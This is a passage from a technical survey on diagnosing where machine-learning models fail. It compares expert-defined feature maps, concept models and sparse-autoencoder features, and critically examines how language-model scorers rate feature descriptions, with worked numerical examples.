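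The special architecture also lowered accuracy on outdoor cats. An ordinary network classified 68% of them correctly, but the concept model in the table managed only 38%. There were 50 such cats in the validation set, so the ordinary network misclassified 16 and the concept model 31. The concept model therefore misclassified at least 15 cats that the ordinary network classified correctly. On indoor cats, the two models were almost equally accurate. If a company planned to release the ordinary network but used the concept model to diagnose its errors, some of the errors it studied would be ones the ordinary network doesn't make. Konforti and colleagues reply that developers can build concept models on top of existing networks, and that the difference in performance is narrowing.

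### Whether people accept named features as explanations

A feature with a clear name may still be a poor explanation. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (2023), collected 48 questionnaires from software engineering researchers. Twenty-nine covered ten misclassified 5s, and 19 covered ten positive film reviews that a model had classified as negative.

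For each input, the assessors saw three possible explanations. One gave the values of the expert-defined features, which for digits were luminosity, orientation and moves. For reviews, they were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. The other two, integrated gradients and LIME, highlight the individual pixels or words, or the larger regions of an image, that most influenced the model. The assessors could select any that seemed a plausible reason for the mistake, or none:

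| Explanation selected | Digits (290 answers) | Film reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-defined features | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

Across both sets, the assessors chose "none" in 28% of their answers, and it was the most common choice for five of the ten digits. This is a problem for the assumption that naming a feature is enough. The assessors surely understood boldness, but they usually did not believe it had caused the mistake.

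The study put feature maps at a disadvantage, however, because the assessors saw three values for a single digit instead of a map. A luminosity of 60 means little to someone who doesn't know whether 60 is unusually low or whether the classifier tends to misread other thin 5s, both of which a map shows. The study also measured plausibility, and a plausible explanation can be false. A highlighted word like "stupid" looks like an obvious reason to call a review negative, which may have helped integrated gradients. None of the options was a group based on learned features, so the results don't show whether such a group would have done better.

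### Failures outside the vocabulary

The result was most lopsided for the 5, where 23 of the 29 assessors chose integrated gradients and only five chose the expert-defined features. The highlighted pixels closed the top of the 5 into a loop, so that it looked like a 9. None of the three expert-defined features measures how nearly closed a loop is, which may explain the result. *DeepHyperion* had reported a similar pattern among the pictures in its map, where the classifier had trouble with bold 5s when part of the figure formed a circle.

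A map without the right axis can still produce a result that is true and looks useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 5s have a nearly closed loop, and the classifier misreads 60% of these but only 1% of the others. Of the 1,000, 200 are bold, and 60 of the bold ones have the loop because thick strokes tend to run together. The classifier will misread about 19% of the bold 5s and 4% of the rest, so "The classifier does worse on bold 5s" is a correct failure hypothesis. But a developer who collects more bold 5s will mostly get ones without the loop, and the classifier misreads only 1% of those.

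In this example, the loop happens to correlate with a property on the list. When it doesn't, the failures scatter across the map and the tester sees no pattern. A large share of errors that no description covers would be one warning sign. Rezaei and colleagues agree that coverage matters when judging such tools, but point out that it depends on the data and the settings, and focus instead on the quality of the descriptions.

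A longer word list helps only up to a point. Doubling PRIME's tags from 100 to 200 would raise the number of combinations per class from about 4 million to 66 million. The search would take longer, and more combinations would pass by chance.

### Grouping first or naming first

Images with similar learned features may share few properties that people can name, which is a problem for methods that cluster images first and describe the clusters afterwards. Rezaei and colleagues took random celebrity portraits and found the 50 nearest images to each in CLIP's space. On average, only 2.91 labelled properties appeared in at least 80% of those images. When they chose images by label instead, they could find 50 portraits that shared an average of 7.55 properties with the starting one. For birds, the averages were 1.46 and 12.34. If a cluster mixes properties in this way, no captioning program can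 describe it both briefly and accurately.

This comparison favours labels, since only one set of images consists of those with the most labels in common. CLIP may also be grouping the portraits by something real that the list leaves out. But a tester who has to describe a group in words will want its members to share something that can be named.

Konforti and colleagues object to names from a separate language model and give an example. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's method returned "man" and another tool returned "native", which could lead developers to work on the wrong problem.

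The case for learned features starts with discovering how models fail. Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, argues that an accuracy figure does not distinguish the different situations in which a model fails, and that clustering the failures is a low-effort way to find those situations. Nobody has to list them in advance. For example, one HUDD cluster contained eyes looking at the middle centre, a direction missing from the model's own set of classes. Zohdinasab and colleagues also had no hand-defined features to fall back on when they tested DeepTheia on pizzas and teddy bears.

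Named features may also fail to match the patterns the model relies on. In the 2023 study, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared the cells of expert-defined maps with clusters of heatmaps for the same failures. The average similarity was about 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that one method's groups fall entirely within the other's. A group of 100 inputs would get that score if the other method separated 23 of them from the rest. The researchers concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

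Most methods that start from named features still depend on learned ones. A neural network assigns PRIME's tags. CAFD finds concepts with CLIP, and its evaluation counts faults by clustering VGG-16's activations. Even in a concept bottleneck model, "medium size" is the output of a network trained on photographs. If most medium-sized birds in those photographs were on water, the output may respond partly to the water, and a reader couldn't tell this from the name. So a readable name needs the same checks as a description of a learned group.

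Testers can cluster failures and describe them in known terms in either order. SEDE clusters failures first and then describes them in the simulator's terms. Testers could instead start by searching combinations of known words, set aside the failures that these account for, and cluster only the rest. People would then spend their time on the failures that no known words describe. If they agreed that one of the remaining groups consisted of 5s with an almost closed top, experts could try to measure that property and add it to the map.

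## Sparse autoencoders as a source of readable learned features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to extract features automatically, as DeepTheia does, but along axes that people can read. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea that a person can name. Much of this work is on language models, so most test inputs in this section are questions and passages of text.

### From activations to sparse features

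A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for each token. A single activation is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that each concept has its own direction and these directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more concepts than it has activations.

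A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers attach to one layer to undo this mixing. It turns the layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of features, h, and then uses the features to rebuild the activations as x̂. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the standard version as:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

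ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimize the loss.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which keeps the features faithful to the original activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a setting λ, which penalises the network for using many features at once. For example, λ might be 0.1, and a feature's direction might have length 1 and be at right angles to those of the other active features. If the feature's strength is 1, turning it off lowers the penalty by 0.1 but raises the reconstruction error by 1, so it stays on. If its strength is only 0.05, turning it off lowers the penalty by 0.005 and raises the error by 0.0025, so the loss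 falls. Every direction has a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

PCA describes every input with the same few axes, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features and uses only a few for any one input. A feature for cooking times, for example, can stay at 0 for a question about football. Neither term of the loss measures whether people can understand the features, but researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of the activations will use concepts that people recognise.

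To describe a feature, a program usually collects passages that activate it strongly and asks another language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label, and an explanation score measures how well the label predicts which other passages activate the feature. The test questions that activate the feature form a group, and the label serves as the group's description. A question usually activates many features, so these groups overlap, unlike the cells of a feature map.

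### Scoring a model feature by feature

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these groups to look for weaknesses. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and its overall score can hide large differences between kinds of question. The researchers therefore calculate a separate score for each feature:

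feature score = sum of (result × activation) ÷ sum of activations

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the activation is the feature's average over the question's tokens. Suppose a feature has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first wrong. The model answers 67% of the questions correctly, but the feature's score is 0.40 because the feature is most active on the question the model gets wrong. The researchers then average the feature's scores across benchmarks.

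A second measure detects gaps in the benchmarks themselves. It divides a feature's total activation in a benchmark by the average total for all features, so a value near 0 means that the benchmark contains little of what the feature responds to.

The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and social bias. Its autoencoder has about 65,000 features. Among the highest-scoring were features labelled as programming loops and as the assistant expressing a commitment to help. Low-scoring features included dates, cooking times, palindromes, the addition sign, and "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Bohacek and colleagues also report a weakness involving appeals to intuition, which they say had not appeared in the literature before.

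The label about polite rejection is easy to misread. The feature's activations come from the question, and the score records whether the model answered that question correctly. The low score therefore means that the model did badly on questions that activate this feature, perhaps because they mention something offensive. The model may still be able to decline requests politely, which none of the ten benchmarks mainly tests.

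The benchmark gaps are easier to check because anyone can look through the benchmarks, so the findings hold even if the feature labels are imprecise. For Qwen3-4B, another small language model, features for historical events and the Middle East rarely occurred together in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and neither did features for Cuba and military conflict. The researchers searched MMLU by keyword, reviewed it by hand, and confirmed that it has no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also found little about compilers or computer security in SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, and none of its 12 source projects is a compiler or a security tool.

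Most of the features missing from a benchmark are irrelevant to it, though. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of Llama's features, but another language model rated only 5% to 35% of the features as relevant to any given benchmark.

### How well the weaknesses hold up

Bohacek and colleagues tested the stability of their scores by removing a random 20% of the questions and repeating the analysis 100 times. The feature scores barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.014. They also analysed Llama's results using the features of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, and found similar themes among the best and worst features. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningful, because scores for any fixed grouping of many questions, even a meaningless one, would also barely change.

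The researchers also compared the weaknesses they found with those found by AutoDetect, an earlier tool in which language models write and grade test questions in 116 categories. AutoDetect found 43 weak categories for Gemma. The feature scores flagged all 43, but they also flagged the other 73, and a method that flags every category will always include the known weak ones. For Llama, the feature scores flagged 115 of the 116. More than 10,000 of Gemma's roughly 16,000 features counted as gaps, which leaves a tester with little idea of where to start.

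The high count may be partly because rare features can easily get extreme scores. A feature that activates on only one question scores 0 if the model gets that question wrong. When listing the best and worst features of three other models, the researchers kept only those that activated on at least 50 questions and in at least five benchmarks.

The most direct check concerned a low-scoring feature of Qwen3-4B labeled "Foreign languages, names". The researchers wrote a logic question about two people and gave it to the model ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in 80% of the runs without names and 30% of the runs with them. The researchers call this direct evidence of a real weakness.

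It is weaker than that. With only ten runs each, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, even if the names had no effect. The experiment also used a single question and did not try names such as Tom and Jack, so it cannot separate the effect of foreign names from that of names in general. Still, like Detect, it changes a property instead of only observing it, and repeating it with many questions and several sets of names would take little effort.

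Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature may score badly only because it tends to occur in hard questions. The addition sign is probably one such feature, since a model that can add may still fail long problems that contain additions. A tester could adjust for difficulty by comparing these questions with others that similar models get wrong equally often, but the feature scores do not include this adjustment.

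### Grouping questions by described skills

In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also look for readable descriptions of weaknesses in benchmark results, but their method describes the questions before grouping them. A language model first describes the skill that each question requires. A second program turns these descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar skills. K-means clusters these lists, then repeatedly splits each cluster to form a tree with all the questions at the root and single questions at the tips. Finally, a language model works upwards from the tips, summarising the skills below each branch.

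EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness if statistical tests find the model's accuracy significantly below a chosen threshold, both on the branch as a whole and on each direct sub-branch with enough questions. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree does not report "algebra" but checks its sub-branches, and may report abstract algebra instead. Accuracy can differ widely between branches. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry.

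EvalTree runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some of the weaknesses it finds could be due to chance. But when Zeng and colleagues checked the weak branches on held-out questions, accuracy was generally below the threshold, as expected if the weaknesses were real. They also generated training questions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these questions raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same amount of data aimed at mathematics in general.

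Bohacek and colleagues ran both methods on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These are three of the weaknesses each method reported, with the first column covering MATH alone and the second covering the ten benchmarks:

| EvalTree | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|
| Using Vieta's formulas to study the roots of polynomials | Boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context |
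| Vector operations and matrix transformations | Multi-digit numbers |
| Solving systems of linear equations with matrices | Blocks of C# code with curly braces |

The researchers call the two views complementary. EvalTree's list is easier for a developer to use because it names skills to practise. "Boxed numerical answers" describes how a text looks, and the feature may do little more than pick out difficult mathematics. EvalTree's descriptions can also be vague and broad. The first weakness it listed for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B involved "advanced mathematical techniques to evaluate functions, derive patterns, and manipulate sequences and series".

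Autoencoder features have two advantages over EvalTree's groups. The same features apply to every benchmark, whereas EvalTree builds a new tree for each one. EvalTree also relies on another language model's descriptions of the skills that questions require. Autoencoder features come from inside a model, usually the one under test, so they could reveal a distinction that the model makes but those descriptions leave out.

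A readable group can also expose a fault in the scoring. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a branch about ethical and sensitive communication on which much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and GPT-4 appeared weak because it refused them, while voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

### Splitting and absorption

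A feature's label may describe its strongest examples correctly and still give a false impression of the group as a whole. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. One feature of Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and activated on most such words. It did not activate on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. A second feature activated instead, for "short" in its various spellings.

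Chanin and colleagues removed the second feature's contribution, which had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the part of its direction that represented "starts with S", removing the rest no longer had a significant effect. So the feature for "short" also represented "starts with S", in place of the more general feature, which they call absorption.

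The sparsity penalty explains why a feature can stay off for an input that fits it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Using two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations at strength √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, provided that the "starts with S" feature stays off for this word, so training favours keeping it off. The same can happen whenever one concept always implies another, as "algebra" implies "mathematics".

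Splitting is less harmful. In a larger autoencoder, "starts with S" might split into one feature for capital S and another for small s, as Chanin and colleagues observed with the letter L. Both are still easy to recognise, but a tester who finds only one will have an incomplete group of inputs.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 spelling questions about words that start with S, and the model fails on 100 of them, or 10%. Fifty of the questions are about "short", and the model fails on 40 of these. If another feature has absorbed "short", the group for "starts with S" contains only the other 950 questions, and the model fails on 60 of those, or 6.3%. If the model fails on 7% of all spelling questions, the tester will conclude that it does slightly better than usual on words that start with S, when it actually does worse.

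Splitting the remaining 950 questions gives a different kind of error. If 100 of them have a capital S and account for 30 of the 60 failures, the failure rate is 30% in the capital group and 3.5% in the lowercase group. The split is useful to a tester who sees both groups, but one who sees only the lowercase group will again think that the model has no trouble with the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. A tester can reduce its effect by using the feature only to suggest a description, then collecting every question that fits the description, as SemSlicer does. This would return the 50 missing questions to the group.

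### Testing features on new text

First letters are easy to check, but most features have no list of correct answers to check against. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without such a list or a description of the feature. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

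In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested looked readable, with explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to respond to at least half of the new passages, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Poor passages don't explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human annotators judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

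Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Larger autoencoders therefore make finer distinctions, but their groups are somewhat less reliable. These averages exclude rare features and those that need a long context, which made up 51% of the features in the smaller autoencoders and 79% in the largest.

High sensitivity does not rule out absorption. If "short" never activates a feature, the word will not appear among the feature's examples, and a language model asked for similar passages may seldom use it. The feature could then respond to all ten new passages and still fail to activate on any question about "short".

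### Changing one property of an image

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a stricter test on images. They used bird photographs that people had labelled with properties such as the colour and pattern of the breast. For each property, they looked for the feature, or the combination of up to three, that was active on the photographs with that property and inactive on the others.

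A good match can be a coincidence. A feature might match "spotted breast" because it responds to a species that usually has one. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change a single property, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They then calculated:

score = average change in the features for the added property − average change in those for the removed property

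Suppose there are 100 pairs of images. The features for "spotted" turn on in 40 pairs and off in 5, an average change of 0.35. The features for "solid" turn off in 30 and on in 5, an average change of −0.25. The score is 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60. Features that the edits didn't affect would score 0.

The researchers trained autoencoders of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 features. One design, TopK, allows only a fixed number of active features per image. As TopK autoencoders grew, their match with people's labels improved up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A tester who looked only at the match with labels would have chosen a larger autoencoder whose features followed the named properties less well.

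This pattern did not hold in every case. On the bird photographs, scores for a design called JumpReLU stayed roughly steady as the autoencoder grew when the researchers allowed combinations of features. On everyday scenes from which they had removed an object, a design called Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 features, although its scores were lower overall. The limit of three features per property may also lower the scores of large autoencoders, which can split one property across more than three features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the best size depends on the images and the design.

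In every case, the autoencoder features matched the labelled properties much less closely than simple classifiers trained on those labels did. The image network's activations therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders had recovered only part of it as separate features. Comparing features with labels also misses any readable feature for something that nobody labelled.

### Readable features and useful features

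Wang and colleagues asked whether autoencoders with more readable features are also more useful. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and measured readability with explanation scores. They measured usefulness by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept, such as cake. Another language model judged whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

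The rank correlation between readability and steering was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more readable of two randomly chosen autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was stronger for the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared for the least sparse.

The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering considerably, but the correlation between readability and the size of the improvement was −0.07, which is consistent with no link. Wang and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that readability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. They compared readability with the percentage gain from selecting features, not with the steering scores after selection. An autoencoder that starts with a poor score has more room for a large percentage gain.

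Steering also differs from diagnosing failures. A feature for palindromes might be useless for making a model write about palindromes but still pick out a group of questions that the model gets wrong. Researchers could test whether features are useful for diagnosis by giving people the labels of low-scoring features, asking them to predict which new questions the model will fail, and checking whether more readable features lead to better predictions.

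## Using language models in place of human readers

An autoencoder can have a million features. A person working full time would need about eight years to look at them all for one minute each, so researchers usually use language models instead. One model writes a description of each feature, and another, the scorer, tests the description on passages of text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of describing a million features at $200.

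The scorer takes the place of the people in Laina and colleagues' study who picked out images from a description. Its results are useful to a tester only if language models understand descriptions much as people do and a scorer can't do well without using the description.

### Three ways to test a description

Suppose the description is "words for round shapes" and a passage begins "the round bowl and". In simulation, the oldest of the three main tests, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, typically from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the actual strengths, a, and the predicted ones, p, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

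r = sum of (a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(sum of (a − ā)² × sum of (p − p̄)²)

If the actual strengths on the four tokens are 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 55 ÷ √(43 × 75), or 0.97. Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation, because it does not depend on scale. A real test pools tokens from several passages, usually a mix of random ones and those that activate the feature most.

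In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and says which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer says whether they fit the description. It should accept the passage above if "round" is marked and reject it if "and" is marked.

Detection and fuzzing both produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of wrong items rejected)

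Suppose a fuzzing test has 20 correctly marked passages and 5 wrongly marked ones. If the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, its ordinary accuracy is 21 out of 25, or 84%, and its balanced accuracy is ½ × (90% + 60%) = 75%. A scorer that accepted every passage would have an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as for guessing.

Paulo and colleagues devised detection and fuzzing partly because simulation is expensive. They estimate that testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

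The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature's description began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could identify a marked "is" as such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because very many passages contain a linking verb. Detection matters more for grouping test questions by their features, since the members of each group are whole questions.

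### Which passages the test uses

The passages shown to the describing model affect both the description and its score. Paulo and colleagues tested this on a feature that responds to "buffer" and related words. When they showed the model only the strongest examples, it wrote a narrow description about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the feature's whole range led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93.

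A wider range of examples does not always help. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear description about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. Examples from the whole range led only to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, though, descriptions based on a wider range did better, mainly because those based on the strongest examples failed on passages that activated the feature weakly.

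The difficulty of the test also depends on the passages that don't activate the feature. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage is usually about something else, and even a loose description is enough to rule it out. Random images as wrong options made the task easier for Laina and colleagues' participants in the same way. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features instead, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions were not specific enough to distinguish such features.

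*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that settings such as the text collection and the random draw of examples changed scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. These settings also changed which features ranked highest. Comparing two autoencoders' scores therefore means little unless both were scored using the same procedure.

### How closely language models agree with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 descriptions matched the passages that activated the features. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The automatic scores therefore partly predict people's ratings, but they would often rank two descriptions in a different order than people would.

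Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement in *C2R*. Three annotators each studied examples of 30 features, wrote their own description of each, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Language models did the same, with GPT-5 mini making the predictions. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5 mini's. The correlation between people's and the model's per-feature scores averaged 0.74.

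The correlation is lower than the match rate might suggest because scores varied little between features. Average scores for these autoencoders were about 0.92, and one different answer out of 15 moves a feature's score by 0.067, enough to change its rank. With 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 is also compatible with a true value between about 0.5 and 0.87.

A more important limitation is that the annotators used their own descriptions. If a feature activates on "round" and "circular", a person and a language model will both notice, and their predictions will agree even if neither could use the other's description. *SAEExplainer* provides more direct evidence that people can use a written description, because its annotators worked only from one.

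The other recent comparison tests a more complicated judgement. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model more likely to write. For example, a feature might respond to cats and promote words such as "cute". A language model then judges whether a third description correctly connects the first two. Two researchers who did not know the language model's pass-or-fail decisions agreed with them on 38 and 37 of 40 features.

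Agreement on 37 of 40 features is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 80% to 97%. In a larger set of these decisions, a second language model agreed with the first on only 80.4%, so the choice of judge still matters. The 37-of-40 result is also weak evidence about detection or fuzzing, where the scorer has to predict activations instead of judging whether an explanation is convincing.

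### A high score without the description

A test can be faulty even when language-model scorers agree with people. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The results came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions and scores. The language-model scorers had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a simple rule that ignored both the description and the words of the passage reached 0.979.

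The rule accepts a passage if its middle token is marked. It works because of how Neuronpedia's software prepares the test. The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so that point usually falls on the ninth, or middle, token. It then marks the strongly activating tokens, which almost always include the ninth. In passages that do not activate the feature, the software chooses which tokens to mark at random, but it restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time. The marks therefore land in the same positions in every such passage, and almost never on the ninth token.

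If 97% of the correct items and 1% of the wrong ones have a mark in the middle, the rule's balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.97 + 0.99), or 0.98. Counting the marks works almost as well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.969, because the wrong items have 3.6 marks on average and the correct ones 1.9.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen had to infer which version of the software had produced them and use it to reconstruct them. If the marks in the wrong items were in random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, still above the scorers' average, but it would score higher than them in only 523 of 1,001 runs. The result for counting marks is more reliable because it does not depend on where the marks are in the wrong items.

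The current version of delphi, the program that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, has similar problems. Chen built test items with it and found that it always marked the same position in the wrong items. A rule based on that position reached 0.978. The model that wrote the description had also received 10 of the 50 activating passages in each test. Detection avoids the shortcuts based on marks because its passages are unmarked.

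A different weakness of simulation is that a scorer can get a respectable correlation by recognising which passages are active, without knowing which words are responsible. In a set of results that OpenAI released for an older model, the five passages that most activate each unit are listed first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it cannot have used this rule.

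### Whether the shortcuts change the conclusions

None of this shows that language models take the shortcuts. If they had fully used the middle-token rule, they would have scored higher. Chen found only 16 items per scorer where the rule gave the wrong answer. On these, the scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 correctly marked passages and rejected all five incorrectly marked ones. They seem to have ignored the middle mark, but they may have used the number of marks, because their accuracy was somewhat higher for features where counting marks also worked well.

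To remove the position cue, Chen cut passages from ordinary web text at random points, so the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of generating text. Its average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331, but fell to 0.013 when Chen gave it the description of a different feature. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right description and 0.019 with the wrong one. These drops show that both models were using the descriptions.

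Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored higher on them than on the new passages. The position cue may not account for the whole difference, because Neuronpedia's passages were also shorter and more of them activated the feature. But an explanation score from one set of passages isn't an absolute measure of how good a description is.

A tester who only wants to find the best-described features needs scores that rank the features correctly. Jev's scores on the old and new passages had a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores on the old passages had a weaker correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that always predicts activation in the middle. Chen had decided in advance to conclude that the cue distorted the ranking only if the second correlation was reliably higher than the first, and it was not.

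This does not establish that the order is safe. The test used one scorer and 49 features, and when Chen ran the test on artificial scores, it detected no distortion until the position cue had a weight of 0.6. A smaller effect could still change which features rank highest.

### Good scores from untrained networks

A description can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models of several sizes with random numbers, which left the models unable to do anything useful with text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested the descriptions by fuzzing.

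For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were similar to those from the trained network. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model new random noise in place of each word, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the same word. One feature from an untrained network activated on "papers", and its description named that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to activate mostly on one or a few tokens, and those that activated on more varied tokens usually had worse descriptions. The trained network also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had good descriptions,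 but an average score doesn't show this difference.

A tester can easily understand the group of questions that the "papers" feature defines, and the model might do badly on them, but a keyword search would have found the same group. Researchers hoped that features from inside a model would reveal distinctions that an outside description misses, and a good explanation score does not show that a feature does this.

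When Paulo and colleagues kept the trained language model but used an autoencoder with random weights, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with about 0.76 for trained autoencoders and 0.51 for random descriptions. Explanation scores can therefore reveal a useless autoencoder, but possibly not an untrained language model.

### Steady scores and small differences

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how stable such scores are. Chanin, who also led the study of feature absorption, ran the same detection-style test on one autoencoder five times, with a new random seed each time. The average was 0.839 and the standard deviation 0.004. With five runs, the smallest difference between two single scores that chance would rarely produce is:

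2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

This is a fairly low threshold, but many comparisons fall below it. In one of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, their method scored 0.924 and the standard one scored 0.921. They conclude only that their method does not make features less readable, and the scores don't support a stronger conclusion.

Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs three times each. The differences in explanation scores between designs were not reliably larger than the differences between training runs of the same design. Someone who trained each design once and chose the one with the highest score could easily be choosing by luck.

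As with Bohacek and colleagues' feature scores, stability doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. Chanin tested several other benchmarks on artificial data whose true features were known, but couldn't test explanation scores this way because they need real text. Two benchmarks that measure the effect of removing features did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. At some settings, they gave an autoencoder lower scores the longer it trained.

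### Bad descriptions and noisy features

A low explanation score, like a low describability score, may mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no pattern to describe. A developer can rewrite a bad description, but would have to discard a feature with no pattern or retrain the autoencoder. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people tell these cases apart. It shows passages from a feature's whole range, descriptions from three language models, and three scores for each description.

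Three interpretability researchers used DECODE on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. They first compared similar features in pairs. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked fine alone, and the researchers could see the arbitrary gap only by comparing the two. They then judged whether a feature's descriptions fitted its passages and, if not, whether the descriptions had missed a pattern or there was no pattern. Each researcher labelled between 138 and 168 features or pairs by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest.

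All three reached similar results, classing 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. Most of the rest had bad descriptions. If this is right, better descriptions would fix only a small share of the failures.

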